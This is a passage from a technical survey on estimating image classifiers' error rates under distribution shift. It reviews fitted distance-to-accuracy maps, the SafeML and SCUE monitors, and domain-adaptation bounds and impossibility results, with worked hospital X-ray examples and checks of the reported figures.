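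### Outside the fitted range

When a distance is larger than any used to fit the map, no data supports extending the curve or holding it at its last value. The safest output is a message that no estimate is available and a request for labels. A developer could also create stronger shifts and refit the map.

Checking the distance does not catch every unsuitable batch, because a new kind of shift can still produce a familiar distance. Deng and Zheng point out that their method would still predict an accuracy for images of entirely different classes, and that the prediction would be wrong. They suggest using out-of-distribution detection to reject such inputs first.

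### Thousands of synthetic test sets

Deng and Zheng needed many labelled shifted batches, so they generated them by computer. Their first classifier learned to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST training images. To make batches for it, they cut the digits out of the MNIST test images and placed them on patches of photographs. For each batch, they then applied three changes chosen at random from automatic contrast, rotation, colour, brightness, sharpness and translation. This gave 3,000 batches, 2,000 for fitting and 1,000 for validation. For a second classifier, which sorted photographs into 12 classes such as "dog" and "bus", they made 1,600 batches in a similar way from COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs.

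They computed each batch's Fréchet distance from the training images, using the classifier's penultimate layer. The rank correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.91 for both classifiers. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that a larger distance always went with a lower accuracy. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the batches, so even a value of −1 would not show that a straight line predicts accuracy well.

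They fitted a line by robust regression, which gives less weight to batches far from the line. They also trained a small neural network on the Fréchet distance, the average of each feature and a summary of the covariances. Then they tested both on real images. The digits came from SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street) and USPS (scanned digits from the US postal service). The photographs came from the Pascal, Caltech and ImageNet collections and covered the same 12 classes.

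A simple alternative that required no fitting counted a prediction as correct whenever its confidence was above a threshold. The table gives accuracies in per cent. Its last column is the mean absolute error over the five collections, in percentage points.

| | SVHN | USPS | Pascal | Caltech | ImageNet | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 25.46 | 64.08 | 86.13 | 93.40 | 88.83 | |
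| Line | 26.28 | 50.14 | 83.87 | 79.77 | 83.19 | 7.3 |
| Neural network | 27.52 | 64.11 | 87.76 | 89.39 | 91.82 | 2.1 |
| Confidence above 0.7 | 10.09 | 43.60 | 88.34 | 93.28 | 90.17 | 7.9 |
| Confidence above 0.8 | 7.97 | 37.22 | 84.32 | 90.78 | 86.50 | 10.2 |
| Confidence above 0.9 | 7.03 | 32.94 | 78.61 | 87.71 | 81.33 | 14.1 |

The line's predictions were off by less than one percentage point on SVHN but by about 14 points on both USPS and Caltech. It underestimated accuracy on every collection except SVHN. For Caltech, it predicted an error rate of 20% when the true rate was under 7%, so a hospital with a similar result might withdraw a classifier that was working well.

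Caltech's images show one clear object on a simple background, so they are easy to classify. They also look very different from the cluttered COCO photographs, which makes their Fréchet distance large. A map that uses only the distance predicts the same error rate for easy and hard batches at the same distance. The neural network also uses the average features, and Deng and Zheng suggest that it may have learned from similar synthetic batches that simple backgrounds go with high accuracy.

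They also changed the three photograph collections in ways they had not used for fitting, such as shearing the images or covering part of them. The line predicted the error rate reasonably well on six of the nine altered collections and badly on the three from Caltech. The neural network's predictions were closer on all nine.

On photographs, the confidence rule with a threshold of 0.7 was off by an average of 1.2 points, compared with 2.9 for the neural network. On digits, the rule was off by 18 points with the same threshold. Choosing a threshold for new images requires their labels, so nobody could have known in advance where 0.7 would work.

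Five collections are too few to show how reliable the neural network is. Zheng's group collected more for *Label-Free Model Evaluation with Semi-Structured Dataset Representations* (Sun, Hou and colleagues, 2021). They fitted maps on 800 synthetic batches for a classifier of small photographs and another 800 for a digit classifier. They measured the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared miss and so gives extra weight to large misses.

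| Test images | Fréchet distance only | With average features and variances |
|---|---|---|
| 30 synthetic sets of small photographs | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 20 sets of photographs from Flickr | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| 30 altered versions of SVHN | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 sets of digits from Shutterstock | 11.9 | 11.8 |

In these tests the extra statistics barely helped. Predictions were much less accurate on real images than on synthetic ones. Sun and colleagues made the synthetic test sets with changes they had not used in fitting, but they think the synthetic images used for fitting and testing still resembled each other. They proposed a more detailed description of each batch, based on histograms, clusters and unusual examples, which reduced the RMSE on real images to 7.0 for the Flickr photographs and 9.5 for the Shutterstock digits. These errors are still large.

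### One map for many classifiers

A new classifier normally needs a new map, because its features and mistakes are different. Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Evaluate*, trained a single map on many classifiers and adjusted it for each new one. The map is a small neural network that takes three distances as input: Fréchet, Mahalanobis and sliced Wasserstein. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far inputs lie from the average relative to the usual spread, so it responds to rare inputs. The sliced Wasserstein distance compares the groups along many directions.

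The network also receives a short list of numbers that describes the classifier. For a new classifier, Pham and colleagues keep the network fixed and adjust only this list. This takes a few steps instead of a full refit, but the new classifier must still process labelled batches of shifted images. Pham and colleagues made these images with an image generator that changed the lighting, materials, camera position, background or weather, and used a second model to discard images that no longer matched their labels.

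On five image classifiers not used to train the map, the mean absolute error was 3.76 points, compared with 11.80 for Deng and Zheng's method. Averaging each new classifier's accuracy on the most similar labelled batches gave an error of 9.74 points. This averaging used the same three distances, which suggests that most of the gain came from the shared map and not from the distances alone.

### SafeML's threshold and SCUE's curve

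A separate line of work began in safety engineering, where the first concern was when to stop trusting a classifier. In SafeML, Aslansefat and colleagues set a limit on the distance. If the distance exceeds that limit, another system or a person takes over, as when a car prompts its driver to steer.

They also tried to estimate accuracy directly from the distance. For the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, they used the distance itself as the approximate error rate, which is a linear map with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. They acknowledged that some distance measures would need a scaling coefficient.

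On simple artificial data, the results depended heavily on the classifier. In one dataset, no straight boundary could separate the two classes. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance gave an estimated accuracy of 93% for a nearest-neighbour classifier, whose lowest true accuracy in ten trials was 97%. For a linear classifier the estimate was 77%, but the true accuracy averaged 59% and fell as low as 51%. Another distance gave an estimate of 99% for the same linear classifier. The estimates were therefore furthest off for the less accurate classifier. The training and test data came from the same source, so the experiment did not show how errors grow when the data shift.

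Farhad and colleagues replaced the limit with a fitted curve, the Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate (SCUE). They wanted a continuous number so that users could set a stricter limit in some places, such as near a school for a pedestrian detector. They define uncertainty as expected inaccuracy, so SCUE's output is meant to be a predicted error rate.

Their traffic-sign network was 99.6% accurate on ordinary images. To get more errors, they randomly selected half of the test images and added artificial fog to 75% of the selected images and frost to 75%, so that 50% had both. Accuracy on the corrupted test set was 64%.

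They then sorted the images into those the network had classified correctly and those it had misclassified. Their algorithm uses both groups to build m batches of n images each. In batch i, a fraction i/m of the images are correctly classified and the rest are misclassified. With n = 50 and m = 10, for example, the first batch has 5 correctly classified images and 45 misclassified ones, the second has 10 and 40, and so on. The batches' error rates are therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1. The algorithm shuffles each batch and measures its distance from the training data.

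For distances based on cumulative distribution functions, Farhad and colleagues found that a degree-2 polynomial was enough, since higher degrees reduced the RMSE too little to justify the complexity. They then clipped the curve. If d_min and d_max are the smallest and largest distances in the fit,

SCUE(d) = 0 if d < d_min, the polynomial if d_min ≤ d ≤ d_max, and 1 if d > d_max

Clipping prevents impossible error rates and makes the monitor raise an alarm for extreme distances. It suits SCUE's own batches, whose error rates range from 0% to 100%, but it would work poorly for the earlier X-ray example. The predicted error rate there would jump from 24% at a distance of 0.30 to 100% at 0.31. Below 0.02 it would be 0%, even though the least shifted batch had an error rate of 5%.

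### SCUE on familiar and new corruptions

Farhad and colleagues tested SCUE on other traffic-sign images with three pairs of corruptions: fog and frost again, frost and snow, and two kinds of blur. They rejected every batch whose SCUE was above 0.5. They counted a rejection as wrong if fewer than half of the batch's predictions were incorrect, and a batch as missed if they accepted it although more than half of its predictions were incorrect. Each cell gives the number of batches rejected, wrongly rejected and missed.

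| Distance | Fog and frost | Frost and snow | Motion and defocus blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramér-von Mises | 9 / 3 / 2 | 12 / 6 / 2 | 15 / 7 / 0 |
| Anderson-Darling | 10 / 4 / 2 | 16 / 10 / 2 | 15 / 7 / 0 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 11 / 0 / 1 | 14 / 7 / 3 | 13 / 5 / 0 |
| Wasserstein | 14 / 7 / 2 | 20 / 13 / 1 | 16 / 8 / 0 |
| DTS (a weighted Wasserstein distance) | 17 / 9 / 1 | 19 / 14 / 3 | 23 / 17 / 1 |
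| Epps-Singleton | 11 / 4 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 4 | 16 / 9 / 0 |

On the new blurs, SCUE missed almost no bad batches, but over half of its rejections were wrong. Across all six distances, the share of wrong rejections was 38% for fog and frost, 62% for frost and snow, and 54% for blur. The curve tended to predict too many errors when the corruption was unfamiliar, which is safer for a monitor than predicting too few.

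The best result in the table, for Kolmogorov-Smirnov on fog and frost, is doubtful. The number of bad batches equals the number rejected, minus those rejected wrongly, plus those missed. It should be the same for both distances, but it is 9 − 3 + 2 = 8 for Cramér-von Mises and 11 − 0 + 1 = 12 for Kolmogorov-Smirnov. Unless the two distances were tested on different batches, at least one of these table entries is wrong.

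Most of the bad batches in this test may have been unlucky draws from one mixture of images. If each image had a 36% chance of error, the average for the corrupted test set, about 1 or 2 in 100 random batches of 50 would have more than 25 errors by luck, and nearly a quarter would have more than 20. The reported counts have similar proportions, with about 8 batches above an error rate of 0.5 and 132 to 142 above 0.4. SCUE would still have found the batches with the most difficult images, but that is a different task from predicting the error rate as fog gets thicker.

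With a limit of 0.4, SCUE did far better than SafeML's fixed thresholds. Using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, it rejected 139 batches, 16 of them wrongly, and missed 15 bad ones. The old SafeML threshold rejected 89, 72 of them wrongly, and missed 97. A newly tuned threshold rejected none and missed 104. But the old threshold came from an experiment that excluded a class of sign, and the tuned one was too high to reject any batch. The counts also imply different numbers of bad batches, 138 for SCUE and 104 for the tuned threshold, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the curve itself improved the monitor.

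### Why SCUE's batches make the relation look strong

A real shift changes which images arrive, and the error rate depends on how the classifier handles them. SCUE's algorithm reverses this order. It sets the error rate first and then selects images to match, so distance rises with error almost automatically.

Let F_T, F_C and F_W be the cumulative distribution functions of one feature for the training images, the correctly classified images and the wrongly classified ones. A large batch with error rate e has the function (1 − e)F_C + eF_W. If the correct images are distributed like the training images, then F_C = F_T, and the gap between the batch and the training data is

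(1 − e)F_T + eF_W − F_T = e(F_W − F_T)

Both the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and the Wasserstein distance are then exactly proportional to e, so any feature that differs between right and wrong predictions will produce a rising line. In practice, the correct pile also contains foggy images that the network recognized. This makes the relation less exact, but with mixed piles the distance still tends to rise with e.

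Suppose the wrong images have a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of 0.4 from the training images, so the fitted map is e = d / 0.4. A light mist then changes every image and moves the batch to a distance of 0.2, but the network still recognizes 98% of the signs. The map predicts an error rate of 50% when the true rate is 2%. By testing batches with different densities of mist added, the developer would have learned that the error rate can be low at a distance of 0.2.

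The algorithm supplies batches at every error rate, which may be hard to achieve with real shifts. Its curve is suitable if deployment changes only how often the same easy and difficult images occur. A developer who expects other changes needs to keep the images from each shift together and accept whatever error rates result.

### SCUE's reported fit

For the Epps-Singleton distance, a polynomial did not describe the data well, so Farhad and colleagues tried two other curves. They reported an RMSE of 0.3313 and an R² of 0.8081 for a logarithmic curve, and 0.3399 and 0.6221 for a sigmoid. R² is the share of the variance in the error rates that the curve accounts for:

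R² = 1 − RMSE² / variance

The two logarithmic figures imply a variance of 0.3313² / (1 − 0.8081) = 0.57. But values between 0 and 1 can have a variance of at most 0.25, which occurs when half are 0 and half are 1. The two figures therefore cannot describe the same errors on a 0-to-1 scale. The sigmoid's figures imply a variance of 0.31, which is also impossible. The two variances should also be equal, because both curves were fitted to the same data.

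If the error rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the algorithm is designed to make them, their variance is 0.083. An RMSE of 0.33 would then be worse than always predicting 50%, which has an RMSE of 0.29. If the R² of 0.81 is correct, the RMSE would be about 0.13, so the curve would typically miss a batch's error rate by about 13 percentage points, even on the batches used to fit it.

### Later work on SafeML and SCUE

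Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) repeated the SCUE method with a different traffic-sign network and 1,500 batches of 50 images. Several of SCUE's developers worked at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software-engineering institute. SCUE was 0 for seven of ten batches of ordinary traffic signs and at most 0.112 for the other three. For ten batches of SVHN house numbers, it was between 0.88 and 1.

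A house number is not a traffic sign, so every prediction on SVHN had to be wrong and the high values were appropriate. But this is an easy case, and a simple detector of unfamiliar images would do as well. A second demonstration, closer to a real shift, used a person detector trained on COCO. SCUE was at most 0.152 on COCO and between 0.434 and 0.466 on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. Fraunhofer IESE reported no true error rates for either collection, so these results show that the images differed but not whether SCUE predicted the error rate accurately.

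Later work at the University of Hull, where SafeML began, returned to a yes-or-no signal. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) simulates a line of automated vehicles that read speed limits from traffic signs. The program computes a Wasserstein distance for each of the three colour channels and tests whether chance could explain it. If the smallest of the three p-values is 0.01 or less, the program marks the sign as unreliable. A Bayesian network, which combines probabilities from several sources, then weighs this mark with the vehicles' speed, spacing and sensor quality. This method needs no distance-to-error map, but the mark does not distinguish a shift that causes a few errors from one that causes many.

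In *Q-SafeML*, Dunn, Aslansefat and Papadopoulos (2025) adapted the approach to classifiers that run on quantum computers, using simulated hardware. They compared four distance measures with accuracy on four small datasets. The strongest correlation was 0.54, but with only four datasets it would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. It was also positive, so accuracy was higher where the distance was larger. This is possible because they measured the distance between a classifier's correct and incorrect predictions, not between calibration and deployment inputs. Computing this distance requires labels, so it can't be done on an unlabelled deployment batch.

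## The assumptions that connect distance to error

Suppose a hospital's X-rays fall into three groups. In group A, with 60% of the images, the patients stand. In group B, with 30%, they sit, and in group C, with 10%, they lie in bed. The classifier is wrong on 2% of the images in A, 2% in B and 30% in C, so its error rate is

0.6 × 2% + 0.3 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%

A second hospital has 20 percentage points fewer images in A and 20 more in C, so its shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. Its error rate is 10.4%. A third hospital also has 20 points fewer in A, but 20 more in B, so its shares are 40%, 50% and 10%. Its error rate is still 4.8%.

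The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference in frequency for any set R of inputs:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(R) − Q(R)| = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The second and third hospitals are both at a distance of 0.2 from the first. A map that uses only this distance has to predict the same error rate for both, so it must be wrong by at least 2.8 points for one of them.

A fourth hospital has exactly the same mix of images as the first, but its doctors define pneumonia differently. The distance between the two sets of images is 0 by any measure. If the new labels contradict the classifier on half of the images in A, the error rate is 33.6%, and other definitions could produce any rate from 0% to 100%.

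### Bounds when only the inputs change

Covariate shift excludes the fourth hospital, because it leaves the conditional error η(x) unchanged. The change in the error rate then depends only on the frequencies:

err(Q) − err(P) = Σₓ (Q(x) − P(x)) · η(x)

Each distance gives a limit on this sum if η meets a suitable condition.

**Total variation.** Frequencies add up to 1, so whatever some inputs gain, others lose, and the total gain is the total variation distance. Moving frequency from one input to another changes the error rate by at most the difference between their conditional errors. Therefore

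|err(Q) − err(P)| ≤ TV(P, Q) × (max η − min η)

For the second and third hospitals, the limit is 0.2 × 28 = 5.6 points. The second hospital's error rate rises by exactly that much.

**Wasserstein distance.** Suppose η is L-Lipschitz, which means that the conditional errors of two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them. Turning P into Q takes an average move of W(P, Q), so

|err(Q) − err(P)| ≤ L × W(P, Q)

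**Maximum mean discrepancy.** A kernel assigns each function a norm, which is larger for functions that are large or change quickly. The family of functions that MMD searches contains those with a norm of at most 1. If the norm of η is at most B, then η/B is in that family, and

|err(Q) − err(P)| ≤ B × MMD(P, Q)

To compare the three bounds, we place A, B and C at 0, 1 and 2 on a scale of how far the patient reclines. The conditional error rises by 28 percentage points between B and C, so L is 0.28. With the kernel exp(−(x − y)²), the smallest-norm function that fits the three conditional errors has a norm of about 0.32. All figures in the table are in percentage points.

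| | Actual change | Total variation limit | Wasserstein limit | MMD limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second hospital (A to C) | 5.6 | 5.6 | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| Third hospital (A to B) | 0 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 7.2 |

The Wasserstein distance is larger for the harmful shift here, but only because C is furthest from A on this scale. If the feature values were 0 for A, 1 for C and 2 for B, the harmless shift would have a distance of 0.4 and the harmful one 0.2.

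The first two inequalities are also standard tools in other fields. For example, *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games* (2021) states them for games with several learning agents.

The conditions on η can be hard to meet. Suppose 30% of the images near the classifier's decision boundary, on either side, come from patients with pneumonia. The classifier is then wrong 70% of the time on the side where it answers "pneumonia" and 30% of the time on the other. Two almost identical images can therefore have conditional errors 40 points apart, so no finite L exists. A Gaussian kernel has the same problem, because every function with a finite norm is smooth and can't jump at the boundary.

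### Choosing a distance that is sensitive to errors

All three bounds have the same form. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, study distances that pick the function f from a class F whose averages differ most:

D(P, Q) = max over f in F of |E_P[f] − E_Q[f]|

Here E_P and E_Q are averages over the two distributions. For total variation, F contains the functions whose values span at most 1. (Sriperumbudur's team allow values from −1 to 1, which doubles the distance.) For Wasserstein, F contains the 1-Lipschitz functions, and for MMD, those with a norm of at most 1. In each case, the distance limits the change in the error rate if F contains η or η divided by a constant. If F contains nothing that resembles η, the distance can be zero while the error rate changes.

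The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance on a single feature also fits this form, with functions that are 1 up to some cut-off and 0 above it. It limits the change in error only if η depends on that feature alone. The multiplier is then the total size of η's rises and falls along the feature. If the classifier's errors depend on a combination of features, computing a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance for each feature separately gives no limit.

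The Fréchet distance does not have this form. For Gaussian features, its square root is at least as large as the ordinary Wasserstein distance, so L times the square root is a valid limit. For other features, the Fréchet distance can be zero even when the two distributions differ, so it does not provide a valid limit in general.

In principle, the ideal class contains only η. The distance would then equal the absolute change in the error rate, which is 5.6 points for the second hospital and 0 for the third. But a developer who knew η for every input could find the new error rate by averaging η over the new inputs, and would not need a distance.

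A very large class is safer but needs far more data. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) point out in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* that using total variation to test whether n yes-or-no features are uniformly distributed requires a number of samples proportional to 2^(n/2), which is about 10¹⁵ for 100 features. With continuous features, no finite number of samples is enough. Two finite samples of such features almost never share a value, so the total variation distance between them is 1 even if they come from the same hospital.

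Bun and colleagues therefore limit F to simple yes-or-no rules, such as a small decision tree that picks out a subgroup of patients by their medical features. The number of samples needed is then at most proportional to d/ε², where ε is the smallest difference worth detecting and d is the VC dimension of F. The VC dimension measures how flexible F is by the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. A distance based on such trees suits a classifier whose mistakes are concentrated in subgroups that a small tree can describe. It could miss a shift towards faintly blurred images if no small tree can detect the blur.

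### A bound is a range of error rates

A developer who knows the three groups' shares and conditional errors, and that the shift is covariate with a total variation distance of 0.2, can only narrow the error rate to between 2.0% and 10.4%. The lowest value occurs when C's entire share moves to A or B. The bound does not make the middle of this range more likely than its ends, so the midpoint, 6.2%, would be an arbitrary guess.

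Bounds are useful when somebody needs a worst case. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, 2022) describes a procedure that randomly changes each input, for example its colour or brightness, before classifying it. The procedure guarantees a minimum accuracy for every shift within a chosen Wasserstein distance, where the distance measures changes of that type. A hospital could use this minimum to decide whether a classifier is safe under any change of brightness up to some limit, but it would not learn the classifier's actual accuracy after deployment.

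With real images, the bound is often too loose to help. The network that recognized hospital systems from X-rays correctly identified about 99.9% of NIH images. If it did as well on images from the other systems, the total variation distance was at least 0.998, and the bound allows the error rate to change by almost the full range of η. The calibration sample may also contain no images like the new ones, in which case the developer does not know the range of η either.

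### When the labels may change too

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, do not assume covariate shift. They ask how much the error rate of a classifier h from a class H, such as all linear classifiers, can rise from the old distribution P to the new one Q. Their simplest bound on the new error rate is the sum of the old error rate, twice the total variation distance between P and Q, and the average difference between the old and new labels. They reject this bound for practical use because total variation is hard to estimate and includes differences between P and Q on sets of inputs that are irrelevant to the errors of classifiers in H.

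Their main bound replaces total variation with a discrepancy that depends on H:

disc(P, Q) = max over h, h′ in H of |P(h ≠ h′) − Q(h ≠ h′)|

Here P(h ≠ h′) is the share of old inputs on which two classifiers disagree. A developer can count disagreements without labels. The bound also needs the joint error λ, which is the lowest total of old and new error rates that a single classifier in H can achieve:

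λ = min over f in H of (err_P(f) + err_Q(f))

The result is

err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + disc(P, Q) + λ

The proof takes three steps. Let f be the classifier that achieves λ.

1. On new inputs, h can be wrong only where f is wrong or where h and f disagree, so err_Q(h) ≤ err_Q(f) + Q(h ≠ f).
2. By the definition of the discrepancy, Q(h ≠ f) ≤ P(h ≠ f) + disc(P, Q).
3. On old inputs, h and f can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so P(h ≠ f) ≤ err_P(h) + err_P(f).

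Adding these up gives the bound, because err_P(f) + err_Q(f) = λ.

If the old error rate is 5%, the discrepancy is 4 points and λ is 3%, the new error rate is at most 12%. The developer can measure the first two numbers using old labels and new images, but λ depends on the new labels. If the fourth hospital's definition of pneumonia contradicts the old one, no classifier does well at both hospitals, so λ is large even if the discrepancy is 0.

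The bound can be loose even when nothing has changed. If 10% of the labels are random mistakes that no classifier can predict, the best classifier has an error rate of 10% at both hospitals and λ is 20%. The bound for that classifier is 10% + 0 + 20% = 30%, three times its true error rate.

Estimating the discrepancy from samples adds another term. With m unlabelled inputs from each distribution and a class of VC dimension d, the bound holds with probability 1 − δ after adding

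4 × √((2d log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m)

Linear classifiers on 100 features have a VC dimension of 101. With 10,000 inputs from each hospital and δ = 0.05, this term is 1.79. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound places no limit on the error rate here. The theorem shows which quantities matter, but few developers could get a useful bound from it.

Later bounds use other measures of discrepancy and error. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) concludes that they all contain the error on the old distribution, a divergence between the old and new inputs, and a term that usually requires at least some labels from the new distribution to estimate. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) replaces that last term with an assumption about how strongly the true labels can disagree with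 the classifier.

### Covariate shift alone is not enough

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no algorithm can guarantee low deployment error unless both the discrepancy and λ are small, even under covariate shift.

In one of their examples, inputs sit at evenly spaced positions on a line. The old inputs occupy the odd positions and all have the label 0, while the new inputs occupy the even positions and all have the label 1. With 1,000 positions of each kind, the percentages of old and new inputs that fall in any interval differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is only 0.001. Yet a classifier that always predicts 0 is right on every old input and wrong on every new one.

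This is covariate shift, because every position keeps its label. It also satisfies the earlier bounds. The total variation distance is 1, since the two groups share no positions. The Wasserstein distance is one step, but the conditional error jumps from 0 to 1 within one step, so the limit on the change in error rate is 100 percentage points.

Real images have the same difficulty. No two X-rays are identical pixel for pixel, so a new hospital's labels can never contradict the old ones on the same image. The covariate shift assumption therefore rules out very little without a second assumption that similar images have similar labels. The odd and even positions violate that second assumption as badly as possible.

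The general theorems cover covariate shift with a small discrepancy and covariate shift with a small λ. In both cases, for every learning algorithm and any number of samples, some labelling of the new inputs gives the algorithm at least a 50% chance of an error rate of 50% or more. The proof uses two labellings that agree on all the old inputs and disagree on almost all the new ones. The algorithm receives the same data under both labellings, so its two error rates add up to about 1.

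The same construction shows that no estimate of the error rate can be accurate under both labellings. If a classifier's error rate is 2% under one labelling and 98% under the other, any single estimate is wrong by at least 48 percentage points under one of them.

### Identical inputs, different error rates

Garg and colleagues state that, for an arbitrary classifier, old labelled data and new unlabelled inputs determine the new error rate only if they also determine how the new labels depend on the new inputs. Either covariate shift or label shift can provide that link, but a developer has to know which one applies.

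For example, suppose X-rays are either cloudy or clear, and the classifier answers "pneumonia" whenever the X-ray is cloudy. At the old hospital, half the patients have pneumonia. X-rays are cloudy for 90% of the patients with pneumonia and 30% of those without it, so 60% of all X-rays are cloudy and the classifier's error rate is 20%. At a new hospital, only 36% of X-rays are cloudy.

If this is covariate shift, the classifier is still wrong on 25% of cloudy images and 12.5% of clear ones, so its error rate falls to 17%. If it is label shift, the share of patients with pneumonia must have dropped to 10%. Most patients are then healthy, 30% of the healthy ones still have cloudy images, and the error rate rises to 28%. The images are the same in both cases, so every shift distance is the same.

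(Garg and colleagues' own example uses two overlapping bell curves. They state that the two assumptions give different error rates for every classifier. There is an exception: if the classes were equally common at first and the classifier's cut-off lies midway between the curves, the two rates coincide.)

A developer who knows that the shift is covariate can predict the new error rate better by weighting the calibration errors than by using a distance, provided that every kind of new input also occurs in the calibration sample. Each calibration input gets the weight Q(x)/P(x), its frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in calibration, and the weighted average of the errors is the new error rate. In the first example, the weights for A, B and C are 2/3, 1 and 3 at the second hospital, which give the correct 10.4%, and 2/3, 5/3 and 1 at the third, which give the correct 4.8%. Reducing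 the shift to one number discards the information that distinguishes the two hospitals. With images, however, the weights are hard to estimate, and the weighted average varies a lot unless the sample is very large.

Reweighting also predicts the wrong error rate if the labels have changed. In another example from *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, inputs lie between 0 and 1. With one choice of its parameter, the old labels are 1 up to 0.7, 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. A classifier that outputs 1 below 0.7 and 0 above it is wrong only above 0.9. If all the new inputs are above 0.9, reweighting predicts an error rate of 100%. That is correct if the labels there are still 1, but the true error rate is 0% if they have become 0.

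More unlabelled inputs cannot solve this problem. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for classifiers that return a list of plausible labels for each input. It constructs two new populations with the same inputs but different hidden labels. Without labels from the new population, any method that includes the right label often enough for every class in both populations must return unnecessarily long lists for one of them. This holds even with unlimited unlabelled inputs, but a labelled sample from the new population helps.

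### Learners that may refuse

Since no method can succeed on every shift, an algorithm could be allowed to refuse some of them. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define such an algorithm. It receives labelled training inputs and unlabelled deployment inputs, and either rejects the deployment inputs or returns a classifier. It has to meet two conditions with high probability:

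- **Soundness:** if it accepts, the classifier's error rate on the deployment distribution is at most ε.
- **Completeness:** if the training and deployment inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

Without the second condition, an algorithm could satisfy the first by always rejecting. Even with both conditions, the algorithm may reject any real shift, including a harmless one like the third hospital's. In the basic version, some classifier in the class labels both distributions perfectly, so λ is 0.

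Such an algorithm can compare moments, which are averages of products of features. It rejects if any moment up to some degree differs too much between training and deployment. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and uses its sign as the classifier. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments. If the moments match, a polynomial that is close to the right answer in training stays close in deployment. The guarantee applies to classes whose members can be enclosed tightly between two polynomials, one above and one below. The amount of computation grows quickly, since 100 features have about 4.6 million moments up to degree 4.

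Another way is to look for inputs whose labels the training data do not determine. Suppose the true boundary between two classes is a straight line, and the training data narrow its position to a thin wedge. Every line that fits the data classifies inputs outside the wedge the same way, so the classifier can be wrong only inside it. The algorithm counts the deployment inputs in the wedge and rejects if there are too many. Shifts that occur entirely outside the wedge do not affect the result. This count is much more closely related to the classifier's errors than a general shift distance is.

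Klivans and colleagues prove that such algorithms can be efficient for some simple classes, including linear classifiers and small decision trees, when the training inputs follow a convenient distribution such as a Gaussian. For some other classes, such as convex regions, the running time must grow exponentially with the number of features, even though ordinary learning is much faster.

If no classifier labels both distributions perfectly, the guarantee weakens to an error rate of at most a constant times λ, plus ε. Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. An accepted batch is therefore guaranteed a low error rate only if λ is low, and the algorithm cannot check λ.

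Rejecting a whole batch is imprecise when only some of its inputs are unfamiliar. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) describes how to turn an algorithm that accepts or rejects whole batches into one that abstains on individual inputs.

### Shift multiaccuracy

When λ is not 0, the sharper guarantees for these algorithms still contain an unnecessary term. They limit the new error rate to λ plus the lowest error rate of any classifier in H on the old data, plus ε. With 10% random label mistakes and no shift, the first two terms are 20% and 10%, which gives the same factor of three as before.

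Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the middle term. The key is a quantity called the shift multiaccuracy error:

SM(h) = max over f in H of (Q(h ≠ f) − err_P(f))

If SM(h) is close to 0, h disagrees with each classifier f in the class on new inputs at most about as often as f was wrong on old ones. A developer can estimate SM(h) without new labels, because the disagreement rate can be measured on unlabeled new inputs and f's error rate on old labeled ones.

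To get from there to the error rate, let f again be the classifier that achieves λ. On new inputs h is wrong only where f is wrong or where they disagree, so

err_Q(h) ≤ err_Q(f) + Q(h ≠ f) ≤ err_Q(f) + err_P(f) + SM(h) = λ + SM(h)

Stavropoulos also shows that training can make SM(h) almost as small as the discrepancy. The limit on the new error rate then no longer includes the old error rate and is just λ plus the discrepancy. In the example with 10% random mistakes and no shift, this lowers the limit from 30% to 20%.

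The improvement requires a new way of training, which may produce a classifier that answers partly at random. Suppose 90% of inputs have the label 1, no feature helps to predict which, and H contains only "always 1" and "always 0". If nothing changes after calibration, always answering 1 has an error rate of 10%, but its SM is 0.1, so its limit is 30%. A classifier that randomly answers 1 for 90% of inputs has an SM of 0 and a lower limit of 20%, but a higher error rate of 18%. For a classifier already in use, SM(h) can be as large as its old error rate plus the discrepancy, which leads back to the older bound.

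SM(h) still leaves the joint error λ unknown. Stavropoulos proves that SM(h) is exactly the largest possible value of err_Q(h) − λ over all ways of labelling the new inputs, so it measures only how much h's error can exceed λ. SM(h) would be the same at the fourth hospital as at the first, despite the fourth hospital's new definition of pneumonia.

### What a fitted map needs

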